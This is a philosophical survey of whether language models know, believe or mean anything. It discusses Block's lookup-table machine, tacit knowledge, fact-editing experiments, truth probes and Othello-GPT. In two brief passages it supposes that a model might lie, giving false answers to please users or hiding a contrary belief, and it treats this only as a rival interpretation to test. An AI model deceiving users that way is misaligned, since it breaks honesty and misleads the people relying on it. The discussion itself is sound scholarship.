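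The word "answers" in the first step has two senses. In one sense, anything that supplies the right information answers a question, as a railway timetable answers the question of when the last train leaves. The observation that a chatbot answers questions is then beyond dispute, but the timetable shows that it does not imply knowledge. In the other sense, to answer is to understand a question and tell someone something in reply. Cappelen and Dever clearly mean this second sense, since they say that the chatbot understands the question and they count answering as a speech act, something that an agent does on purpose. The step to knowledge is then easy, but a sceptic will deny that anyone has observed a chatbot answering anything.

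They acknowledge this worry and compare it to a dispute about the Loch Ness monster, in which a sceptic who doubts the monster will also doubt the sightings. They reply that no starting point would satisfy every sceptic, and that theirs relies on reactions that people without a theory to defend almost always have.

Cappelen and Dever also argue that people who say ChatGPT told them something are not speaking loosely, because they stand by the remark when questioned. Someone who complains that a refrigerator is angry will take it back and explain that the ice machine keeps switching off. But someone who says that ChatGPT gave directions from Heathrow to central London will not take it back, and will probably add details about the route. However, a passenger who says "The timetable told me the last train leaves at ten" will also stand by the remark, without thinking that timetables know anything.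 A speaker who refuses to retract a remark takes it to be true, but may not be using "told" in the richer sense that implies knowledge.

Cappelen and Dever also support the first step by claiming that human beings are very good at detecting minds, with a success rate they would put at well over 99 per cent. We don't mistake refrigerators for thinkers or other people for furniture. This record is limited evidence, because until recently hardly anything without a mind could hold a conversation. The closest precedent is ELIZA, which seems to have fooled some people for a while. Cappelen and Dever deny that ELIZA had a mind, partly because a short conversation exposes it and partly because it "merely produced canned linguistic outputs governed by some simple algorithms". The second reason appeals to how the program worked, and they reject reasoning of this kind when sceptics call a language model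 "just autocomplete". They should probably rest their case against ELIZA on its conversation alone.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned against describing these systems with loaded words such as "knows" and "believes". DeVita (2026), in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, proposes to speak of a query, an information base and an output instead. These are more neutral terms to start from, but nobody can observe an information base by reading what a model writes. We can observe that a model asked about capitals, in many different wordings, reliably outputs text that a competent reader would mark as correct. Nobody can dispute that, but it doesn't follow from the ordinary meaning of the words that the model knows the capitals. Cappelen and Dever would have to argue that knowledge is the best explanation of this behaviour. That is a respectable argument,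 but it is longer than the one they give.

### Thermostats and rival interpretations

A familiar objection to inferring beliefs from behaviour is that thermostats would have beliefs too. A thermostat switches the heating on, so it must want the room to be warm and believe that it is cold. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, accepted this conclusion and credited thermostats with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. His *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) held that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs to a machine, as long as we do so conservatively. Dennett also applied the intentional stance to thermostats and, according to the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark*, justified the stance in general on the grounds that it works.

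Most people will want to avoid the conclusion that thermostats have beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a way to avoid it, using the philosopher William Child's distinction between pure and supplemented interpretationism. According to pure interpretationism, a system has any belief that we can suitably interpret it as having. Supplemented interpretationism adds a further condition. Dennett's condition is that attributing beliefs to the system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or as an artefact designed for some purpose. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because its switch and temperature setting already explain everything it does.

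*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a related test, called the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those actions. The explanation they share is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. By contrast, a single mechanism accounts for every click of a thermostat.

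A language model does fairly well on both tests. A belief that Canberra is Australia's capital would connect its direct answers, its corrections of tourists who expect to find the parliament in Sydney, and its use of Sydney as a wrong option in a quiz. The model's arithmetic produces these outputs, but it also produces everything else the model writes, so it does not explain what these outputs have in common.

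Both tests avoid attributing beliefs to a thermostat, but they weaken the idea that behaviour is enough, because we can't tell whether a mechanical explanation would be better, or more unified, without knowing something about the mechanism. Suppose two systems behave identically, but a simple mechanism explains everything one of them does. By Dennett's condition, only the other might be a believer. Under the unity condition, finding one internal mechanism behind all the Canberra outputs would weaken the case for belief, though many people would expect the opposite.

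DeVita thinks that interpretationism attributes too much even in more impressive cases. It would let us say that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess and that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the apartment. DeVita objects that such descriptions may predict behaviour without being accurate, since the computer may only be crunching data about moves. DeVita argues that words like "know" and "want" refer to states of minds and brains, so applying them to AI systems suggests a psychology that those systems lack. DeVita calls explanations in terms of quasi-beliefs "hollow" and says they could also miss rich states in AI systems that have no human counterpart.

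Dispositionalists and interpretationists deny the claim about what these words refer to. Schwitzgebel's alien has no human brain, but it seems arbitrary to refuse to credit it with beliefs for that reason. DeVita's warning about unfamiliar states is more useful. An interpreter who looks only for beliefs and desires will describe whatever a model does in those terms, and may never notice that the terms fit badly.

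Finally, more than one interpretation can fit the same behaviour. Suppose a chat model reliably names Canberra as the capital of Australia. The obvious interpretation is that it believes this and aims to inform us, but it might instead believe that the capital is Sydney and aim to mislead us. Or it might have no beliefs about Australia, believe only that "Canberra" usually follows such questions, and aim to produce the usual word.

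Interpretationists reply that some interpretations explain more than others. According to *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), a hypothesis about a system's beliefs explains its behaviour well if it is sufficiently simpler than the alternatives and predicts accurately across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that haven't occurred. This counts heavily against the hypothesis that the model is lying. A model that secretly believed the answer was Sydney should sometimes act on that belief, for instance when it gains nothing by deceiving anyone. If it never does, the hidden belief and the motive for hiding it only complicate the explanation.

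The interpretation that the model only aims to produce the usual word is harder to dismiss. It predicts mistakes where there is no usual word, as when someone asks for the distance between Australia's capital and an obscure village. If the model gets such questions right, a defender can say that it also has beliefs about what a text would say in those cases. As the questions get stranger, these beliefs about texts have to reflect more facts about Australia, until the two interpretations predict the same output in every case. Davidson would say that there is then nothing left to disagree about. Anyone who still thinks the model may have no beliefs about Australia will have to look for the difference inside the model.

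## The view that the right internal structure is needed too

Some people look inside a model for beliefs because they are representationalists, who hold that a belief is an internal state with a content and a causal role. On this view, a system without such states has no beliefs, however well it behaves. Others look inside because they think the internals are better evidence than the behaviour. Representationalists have to show that two systems could behave identically and yet differ in what they know or believe, and the best-known argument for this is a thought experiment about a machine that nobody could build.

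### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) set out to refute the idea that intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason, is a matter of behaviour. He first made the idea as strong as he could by treating intelligence as the *capacity* to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He chose a capacity over a disposition because an intelligent being might be paralysed, or might think it wise to seem stupid. It is hard to see how a system could merely pretend to have this capacity, since perfect pretence would seem to take intelligence.

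His counterexample relies on the number of possible hour-long typed conversations being finite, since English has a finite number of words and two people can type only so many sentences to each other in an hour. In it, a large and clever team lists all the conversations in which the second party's remarks make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores this list. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine continues this way until the hour is up.

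The machine's replies are always sensible, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies belongs to the programmer who thought of them. Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learned of this method would stop admiring Jones's chess, without changing what they mean by "intelligent".

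Block was writing about intelligence, but the example works at least as well for knowledge. If a judge asks for the capital of Australia, the machine prints "Canberra" because a programmer knew the answer. Dummett had written that we could attribute implicit knowledge of a theory of meaning to a robot as rightly as to a human being if the robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. If Block is right, such behavior is not enough to justify the attribution.

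Block accepts part of Dummett's view. He imagines that we trade with Martians, enjoy their films and publish in their journals, and then discover that their minds process information quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to conclude that they are not intelligent. His argument requires only that at least one kind of processing rules intelligence out. It doesn't establish which kinds are good enough, and Block admits that he can't say much about the "richness" his machine lacks.

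A defender of behaviour can reply that the machine is impossible. Block supposes, for the sake of argument, that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. The list would then need

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

entries, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that a definition of intelligence has to hold in every conceivable case, so a merely conceivable machine is enough to refute it. This is a good answer to someone who defines intelligence or knowledge by behaviour. It does much less damage to Cappelen and Dever, who treat behaviour only as evidence. In fact the calculation helps them, because it suggests that any real system that can talk sensibly about anything for an hour is not using a complete list. Block does warn that a cheaper machine might do as well as most people,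 who get bored and ramble in long conversations. It would combine a smaller list with tricks like ELIZA's.

Another reply adds the condition that the system must produce its answers without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block points out that this concedes his main claim, because the condition concerns how the system produces its behaviour. He also doubts that the condition would exclude every unintelligent machine. A computer could in principle imitate you by calculating the path of every particle in your body, solving the same equations again and again. Block thinks this computer would not be intelligent either, though many people will be less sure of that than they are about the list.

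*Behaviorism and psychologism* considers a third objection, that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour and not its internal processes. For example, an objector might point out that the machine can't discuss this morning's news. Block replies that the programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. Telling the machine the news during the conversation wouldn't expose it either, because its list already contains a sensible reply to every remark the judge could make. It is hard to find a failing in the machine's conversation that an intelligent person couldn't share.

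Block's argument seems to succeed against behavioural definitions, but it gives us no reason to think that language models resemble his machine. It does suggest checking whether a model's answers that depend on the same fact change together. The machine's list contains the word "Canberra" an astronomical number of times, once for each place where the word comes up in a conversation, and erasing one entry would leave the others unchanged. A person who forgot the capital of Australia, by contrast, would get all the questions that depend on it wrong.

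### Davies's three constraints

Martin Davies made this difference central to his 1990 account of tacit knowledge. He concluded that neural networks could not have tacit knowledge in roughly Evans's sense, in which one underlying state serves many sentences. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have such knowledge.

Davies was looking for something between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program has explicit knowledge if, for example, its database contains the statement "Paris is the capital of France" and it retrieves that statement to answer a question. Conformity requires only that the rule fit what the system does. Budding illustrates conformity with a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. The network may conform to two rules, that pointy ears mean a cat and that slit pupils mean a cat. We could find out which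 rule describes it better by showing it a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils, but we could not learn from its answer what mechanism inside the network produced it.

Davies holds that tacit knowledge of a rule requires an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and helps to cause the behaviour, even though the rule is not written down anywhere in the system. As with Quine's two grammars, the rule must guide the behaviour, not just fit it.

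Budding explains the account with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin". It has tacit knowledge of where the attractions are if it meets three constraints:

- **Semantic description:** We can describe its inputs and outputs in terms of what they mean. Many differently worded prompts then turn out to depend on one fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.
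- **Causal systematicity:** The internal processing follows these patterns of meaning. One mechanism, the causal common factor, helps to produce "Paris" in response to every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and another does the same job for the Brandenburg Gate and "Berlin".
- **Syntactic structure:** Prompts that belong together share a physical property that engages the right mechanism, such as a unit that is active whenever a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower. Davies's use of "syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar.

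Suppose that a second network has memorised the right answer to each prompt, with a separate process for each one. Both networks answer "Paris" to three prompts about the Eiffel Tower, so an investigator can't tell them apart from those answers. The investigator can tell them apart by intervening on their internal processes. Altering the common factor in the first network changes all three answers but doesn't affect answers about the Brandenburg Gate, whereas altering one of the memorised processes in the second network changes only one of the three.

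Behaviour can often reveal memorisation too, because a network that has memorised answers to three prompts will probably fail on a fourth. Intervention is needed only when the memorised list covers every prompt anyone might try, as Block's does. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, describes a small network whose behaviour and internal structure changed together as it was trained to do modular addition, the kind used on a clock face. The network first memorised its training examples, scoring 100 per cent on them and poorly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method equivalent to adding positions round a circle, and it did well on new sums. It then lost the parts that had stored the memorised answers.

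The unity condition counts a single mechanism behind a pattern of behaviour as a reason against attributing a belief, whereas on Davies's account such a mechanism is what makes tacit knowledge possible. The conflict is limited, because the unity condition concerns beliefs and desires, and Davies's constraints on tacit knowledge are much easier to meet. The toy network could meet all three, although it can say only two words and doesn't understand what a city is. Budding acknowledges the dispute over whether such states count as knowledge but sets it aside, so someone who agrees with Thornton that they don't can still accept everything Budding says about the internal structure of language models.

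Davies denied that neural networks of the usual kind meet the third constraint. They represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. "Coffee" in "drinking coffee" produces a somewhat different pattern from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". If no property is common to all the inputs about coffee, nothing guarantees that they will engage the same mechanism, so the network can't be causally systematic either. This awkwardly puts a network that has learned to generalise in the same class as Block's list.

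Budding replies that the third constraint is stricter than necessary. A language model begins by converting each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers that we can treat as a position in a space with many dimensions. Words with similar meanings get nearby positions. Budding proposes that inputs with similar meanings need only be close enough together in this space for the model to process them in the same way.

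Relaxing the constraint seems reasonable, since Davies wanted a shared property only because it would lead to shared processing. But closeness doesn't guarantee shared processing. The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are both famous European monuments, so their positions may well be close, yet they need different answers. Budding also credits the embedding layer with work that later layers do. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a word's initial embedding carries no information about the words around it, and the model adds this information layer by layer. Whether two paraphrases engage the same mechanism therefore depends on what happens after the embedding layer, and we can find out only by experimenting on a trained model.

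### Editing facts in a language model

Budding's main evidence is a set of experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. One of the models they used was GPT-J, which is very small and weak by current standards. They wanted to know where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and whether they could change the stored fact.

Meng and colleagues looked for the fact with a method called causal tracing. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. The most important pieces were in the middle layers, in components called multilayer perceptrons, which process each word's position separately. Meng and colleagues suggested that these components work like a store of keys and values, in which the phrase "Space Needle" acts as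 a key and the component returns a value that represents what the model has learned about the Space Needle, including its location.

To test this idea, they replaced one value with another. If the matrix $W$ contains the component's adjustable numbers, $k$ is the key for the Eiffel Tower and $v$ is the old value, then $Wk \approx v$. Their method, rank-one model editing, adds a simple matrix, the product of one column of numbers and one row, chosen so that the same key now returns a new value $v^*$:

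$$(W + ab^{\top})\,k = v^*$$

They chose the new value so that the model would complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome".

If the edit has changed a causal common factor, it should generalise, so that the model also says "Rome" when the question is worded differently, and it should be specific, so that the model's locations for other landmarks stay the same. Budding reports that the edits scored high on generalisation and relatively high on specificity, although a perfectly systematic model would have scored 100 per cent on both. The edits sometimes affected more than the answers to reworded questions. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model said that a person walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate.

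That last result is the most interesting, because a belief about where the tower is should affect much more than answers to direct questions about its location. Someone who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would also change their beliefs about which country it is in and what language the ticket sellers speak. Paraphrases test only whether different wordings lead to the same stored answer. To test for something closer to belief, an investigator would have to check many such consequences, including some that take two or three steps to work out. Even then, a failure would be hard to interpret. The model may have stored "The Eiffel Tower is in France" separately, so changing the city would not change the country. People also hold on to old beliefs that conflict with something they have just learned.

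Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2023 and found that edits worked about as well in other places as in those picked out by causal tracing. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Budding accepts that tracing may not reliably find the common factors, and suggests that they may be spread over several layers, since several layers of a network often do similar work.

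The finding also raises a more basic doubt about whether the edited component controlled the whole family of answers before the edit. Meng and colleagues chose the new value precisely because it made the model say "Rome", so their success shows only that the component *can* control those answers. Similarly, a council can send all the traffic to a new car park by putting up a sign at any of several junctions, but this doesn't show that drivers used to get their directions from a sign there. Causal tracing avoids this problem because it restores the model's own activity, but it mainly identifies places that matter to a particular answer. To establish a common factor, an investigator would have to show that the same piece of the model's original activity matters to all the answers in the family and to few others.

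More recent evidence comes closer to what is needed. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model, turned particular inputs into outputs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* reports that the same core features, or patterns of internal activity, became active for a given concept in English, French and Chinese, and that language-specific parts handled only the final translation. The model also answered some questions by combining facts stored separately. A question in Chinese and its English equivalent have little in common except their meaning, so this shared processing is what Davies's second constraint would lead us to expect.

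Language models probably do have causal systematicity, but to a degree that varies from fact to fact. Meng and colleagues' results make it plausible for simple facts about well-known subjects, but they do not show that a model is systematic about everything it answers correctly. A model could easily use a single mechanism to answer questions about the Eiffel Tower and a handful of memorised phrases to answer questions about an obscure church.

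### Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards

A causal common factor for the Eiffel Tower's location might be just a link between two names. Believing that the tower is in Paris means taking this to be true, but Davies's constraints don't require the network to distinguish true from false. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal representation of truth, a way for the model to tag a sentence as true or false and use the tag when generating text.

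Their reasons for looking inside the model are practical, and they do not claim that every believer must have such a representation. Economists can find out what people really think by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Its behaviour also consists almost entirely of text. However, investigators can inspect and alter every number in the model, which nobody can do with a brain. Complete access is still an advantage, but the point about behaviour is weaker than it was in 2024, because models now also act as agents that write and test software over many steps.

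Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees. The first is accuracy. A probe that reads the representation should give mostly true results on subjects where we would expect the model to be right, because a model's true beliefs should help explain its success. The test can only use settled questions, which excludes claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". But on settled questions, truth nearly always coincides with what is easy to verify online or what scientists accept, so a probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting one of these instead.

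Coherence is partly a matter of consistency. If the representation marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "The dog is to the left of the cup" and mark the denials of both as false. Some probes that researchers had trained to detect truth became unreliable when the sentences contained the word "not". The representation should also cover combinations of sentences, so a probe that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" should work when "and" joins them. An investigator can check coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent model should treat it as certain that it is one or the other. But coherence isn't enough, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as a representation of truth.

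Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on sentences about cities also works on sentences about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, since a representation that varied by subject would be of little use to investigators. They report weak evidence against uniformity in current models, though they expect better techniques to find more of it. This standard has more to do with our methods than with belief. A model that tracked truth differently for every subject might be very hard to read, but Herrmann and Levinstein grant that it would have beliefs in some sense.

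The fourth standard, use, requires the representation to affect what the model writes in the way a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model which of two record players to buy to save money, one costing $50 and the other $75. It recommends the $50 one. An investigator then alters the model's internal activity so that it represents "75 is bigger than 50" as false. If the model now recommends the $75 one, saying it is cheaper, it was probably using the representation. But use is hard to test because a belief has no characteristic effect on behaviour. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write very different things. Testing whether a model uses a representation of grammatical number is much easier, because changing its representation of "people" from plural to singular should change the next word from "are" to "is".

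Of the four, use seems the most important, because information that the model never uses could meet the other three. Use is also the closest to Davies's second constraint, but a model could meet one without the other. Editing the Eiffel Tower's location changes what the model associates with the tower, while changing a truth tag would change whether the model treats a sentence as true without changing the sentence's content. Successfully editing the location therefore doesn't show that a model has the kind of representation Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for. They leave open whether any model has one, and say that if none does, it probably won't be very useful to describe language models as having beliefs.

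### What representations leave unsettled

Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that language models represent the world. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* they collect conditions from rival philosophical theories of representation and argue that models meet them all. Internal states must carry information about the world and help cause the system's behaviour. They must also take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from a selection process, which for a model is training.

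The main example cited for this view is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to produce legal moves without being given the rules or shown a board. Li and colleagues trained probes to read from its internal activity whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. This alone did not show that the model represented the board, because the activity might have recorded only the moves, and the probes might have computed the position from them. The researchers therefore altered the activity to change the state of a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

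The evidence for the other conditions is less direct. GPT-3, an older model trained only on text, learned from examples involving north and east to give correct answers about south and west. This suggests that its representations of the four directions are related as the directions are, but the researchers tested only its answers. Other researchers have suggested that Othello-GPT works out the state of the board with thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge this result and accept that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions to some degree. Their case is strongest for two conditions, carrying information and helping to cause behaviour, and Othello-GPT is convincing evidence for both.

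A representation counts as a belief only if it also combines with desires to guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have the necessary dispositions to act. Coding agents break a task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails, behavior that is natural to describe in terms of beliefs and desires. But users set the goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training produces shallow tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt. If so, an agent's apparent goals may be a mix from several competing sources.

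They consider instability potentially the most serious threat. If a small change in wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to say that any lasting belief is guiding it. One reply is that each conversation creates a new agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the agent playing chess today need not have anything in common with the one that wrote poetry yesterday. Another is that the model has a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things because it is lying. This second reply, like an appeal to performance, needs independent support. Internal evidence might provide it, for example if a representation of the right answer stayed the same while the model's stated answers varied.

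Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to the whole procedure of finding an internal state and checking it against a list of features of belief. They worry that a state could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards without being a belief. It might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls an acceptance, which means treating something as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. For example, an engineer designing a bridge may assume that every lorry crossing it will be overloaded, and consistently base her calculations on that assumption, without thinking it is true.

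A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one context to another, whereas an acceptance depends on what is at stake. The engineer would drop her assumption if someone asked her to estimate the average weight of a lorry. Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too coarse to detect this difference. A probe trained on isolated sentences labelled true or false can show that some internal state correlates with the label, but not whether that state would change if the stakes changed.

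They conclude that researchers should study what models do in a wide range of contexts before looking for the mechanisms. They borrow this advice from neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues argued that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. For language models, the contexts could differ in the instructions, the type of request, the tools available or how much of the earlier conversation the model is given.

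This is a good objection to probes trained on a single list of sentences, but a weaker one to internal methods in general, because an investigator can also use a probe, or edit an internal state, in many different contexts. Friedman and Duede themselves accept that such work is worth pursuing. Block's machine also shows a limit to putting behaviour first. Its list already contains a sensible reply for every context, so varying the context would never reveal that it is only looking up replies.

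The two approaches work better together. An investigator could ask a model to name Australia's capital in a pub quiz, plan a visit to parliament and fill in a legal form, and check whether the same internal state produced the answer each time. She could then give the model good evidence that the capital had moved. If the same state produced all three answers and changed with the evidence, it would look much more like a belief than like an acceptance or an entry in Block's list.

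## The view that a model's outputs express no knowledge of its own

People who deny that a language model's answers express knowledge usually accept that many of the answers are right. They object that the model may only be predicting words, that the words may mean nothing, or that whatever the model knows may have no effect on what it does.

### The next-word argument

Suppose a user gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it continues with "Neil Armstrong". According to Shanahan, the user has really asked which words are most likely to follow that sequence, given the distribution of words in a vast body of public text, rather than who first walked on the Moon. The model does the same thing when it completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". We treat a historical fact and a line from a nursery rhyme very differently, but Shanahan thinks the difference doesn't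 affect what the model does.

Shanahan argues that models at bottom only predict sequences, and that knowing which words are likely to come next is not knowing what those words state. He supports the second claim with the nursery rhyme. Someone can know that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that they know that twinkle twinkle little. Similarly, a model that completes "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi" need not know where Burundi is. He accepts, though, that the model contains this knowledge, as an encyclopaedia does.

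Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call one version of this reasoning the "redescription fallacy". Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, but it doesn't follow that predicting tokens is all the model does. Natural selection likewise rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people do many things besides reproduce. *Deflating Deflationism* adds that predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is itself an arithmetic task. The paper also points out that "it predicts tokens" is true of every output a model could produce, so we can't use it to predict which questions the model will get wrong. If we say instead that the model knows the capitals of Europe, we can predict that it will answer questions about them correctly.

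This is a good reply to the slogan, but it only partly answers Shanahan. He considers whether models have developed internal mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge. He concludes that they have not, because a model by itself cannot check its words against anything outside its text. For him, something can have beliefs about the world only if it can revise its beliefs in light of evidence from the world.

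Shanahan published the paper in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and revised it in February 2023. His main example is a simple question-answering program. He says he is not ruling out beliefs in every system built on a language model, but he thought the systems of the time that could look things up or control a robot were still too limited. Today's coding agents test the code they write, which gives them a modest way of checking words against something other than words. By Shanahan's standard, they have a better claim to beliefs than his example had, though they still lack the shared human life in which he thinks talk of belief belongs.

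Another reply is that knowledge doesn't require direct contact with the world. In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) take this idea from "knowledge-first" epistemology, which explains evidence in terms of knowledge. They follow the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that evidence is knowledge used to reach further knowledge. Kepler worked out from Tycho Brahe's observations that planets move in ellipses, and Newton used Kepler's result to work out his law of gravitation. Newton's evidence therefore included Kepler's conclusion, which nobody could observe directly. If people can build on what others have found out, a model's lack of eyes and ears does not by itself prevent it from learning about the world from text.

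Gomes and Shyam also describe next-token training mathematically. Let $L$ be the set of strings in the training text. The derivative of $L$ with respect to a token $t$ is the set of strings that $t$ completes:

$$\partial_t L = \{\, s : st \in L \,\}$$

For instance, "The capital of Australia is" belongs to the derivative for "Canberra". During training, the model receives such a string and has to predict the token that completes it. Gomes and Shyam conclude that prediction is a way of learning which strings belong to a language, and that it implies nothing about what the learner can then do with the language. But "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is equally good English, so learning which strings belong to the language is not enough to distinguish true sentences from false ones. This is close to Shanahan's original worry.

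Their positive case for knowledge is weaker. They point out that people have used information from AI systems about Go and protein folding to find out more, and infer that this information was already knowledge. But a thermometer reading can also be evidence, and only the scientist who reads it knows the temperature. To show that the model itself knows something, they need it to have beliefs. They suggest that a model believes Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 election if it consistently denies that she won, so their argument relies on something close to dispositionalism.

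### Whether a model's words mean anything

If a model's sentences are meaningless, they can't express knowledge. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that they are meaningless, on the grounds that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with the example of a woman called Sita. She sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, although her listeners would naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. Her intention seems to have determined what "bat" meant. They extend the point to all words, because any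 set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and something has to connect the speaker to one of them.

A natural objection is that small children talk well without having thoughts about linguistic conventions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the necessary beliefs and intentions can be implicit. Citing Evans and Davies, they say that a speaker's implicit beliefs about meaning consist in having concepts that correspond to the words she understands. Her implicit intention is a connection between a thought and her behaviour. For example, Sita means the animal because a thought about the animal led her to speak.

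This condition is fairly undemanding, but they deny that models meet it. A model receives text as numbered tokens, many of which are meaningless fragments, and they say that "bat" gets the same vector, or list of numbers, in either sense. The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, so it cannot detect that its input is language. When Sita is asked the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she draws on her memories of trains, whereas they say a model uses only statistics about tokens.

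The claim about "bat" is true only of the initial embedding. Later layers add context, as Millière and Buckner also note, so the model can represent the two senses differently. Whether the result amounts to a concept depends on what trained models are like, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue mostly from how models are built and trained. Budding's case for tacit knowledge bears directly on their condition, since it starts from Davies's account. The finding that the same features became active for a concept in English, French and Chinese also bears directly on it. Neither proves that a model has intentions, but both make it hard to maintain that it stores only facts about tokens.

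Their most interesting argument doesn't depend on these details. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, and whose texts have the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would presumably end up identical to one trained on ours, so meaning seems to make no difference to what it writes. This case is hard to imagine in full, because the patterns in a text depend on what people are writing about. If "Canberra" meant a kind of soup, the words around it would be different, unless their meanings or the world had changed to match. Some philosophers also hold that what a speaker means depends partly on the surrounding community. Even if we grant the case, they could say that the two identical models' words mean different things, and so mean something.

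Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that models' outputs may refer to Peano because the models learned his name from people who used it for him. Similarly, someone who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it, has said something false about Peano, despite knowing nothing else about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that to borrow a name's reference, a speaker must intend to use it as others did. They cite Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Among the replies that Millière and Buckner survey, Steffen Koch holds that a model's design can replace this intention, because it ensures that the model continues past usage.

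Even if this reply succeeds, it doesn't show that the model knows anything, because a machine can produce meaningful text without knowing what the text says, as a photocopier does when it copies a book.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots. They think we pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text, as we might with an ant's trail that happened to spell a sentence. Mallory (2023) had already developed a full account of this pretence in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, where the chatbot is a fictional character and the text on the screen is a prop that guides what users imagine, as a doll guides a child to imagine a baby.

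Mallory's main example is ELIZA. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet asked him to leave the room soon after she began typing to it. He thought such people were deluded. Mallory doubts this, because someone who believed she had met a new form of life would probably have worried about switching it off. Mallory thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and that she wanted some privacy.

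Pretence can also teach us about the real world. If someone tells us that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine a boot and learn where the town is. Mallory thinks we learn from chatbots and pocket calculators in a similar way, and that how much we should trust them depends on how they work, which is why we can learn the capital of Burkina Faso from a digital assistant but not from a Ouija board.

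The argument is that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless, so people who treat them as meaningful must be deluded or pretending, and pretence is more likely than mass delusion. This depends heavily on the claim that the words are meaningless. If they do have meaning, users may believe, correctly, that the chatbot told them something. Users also seem less ready than theatregoers to withdraw what they say, as Cappelen and Dever's example of directions from Heathrow suggests.

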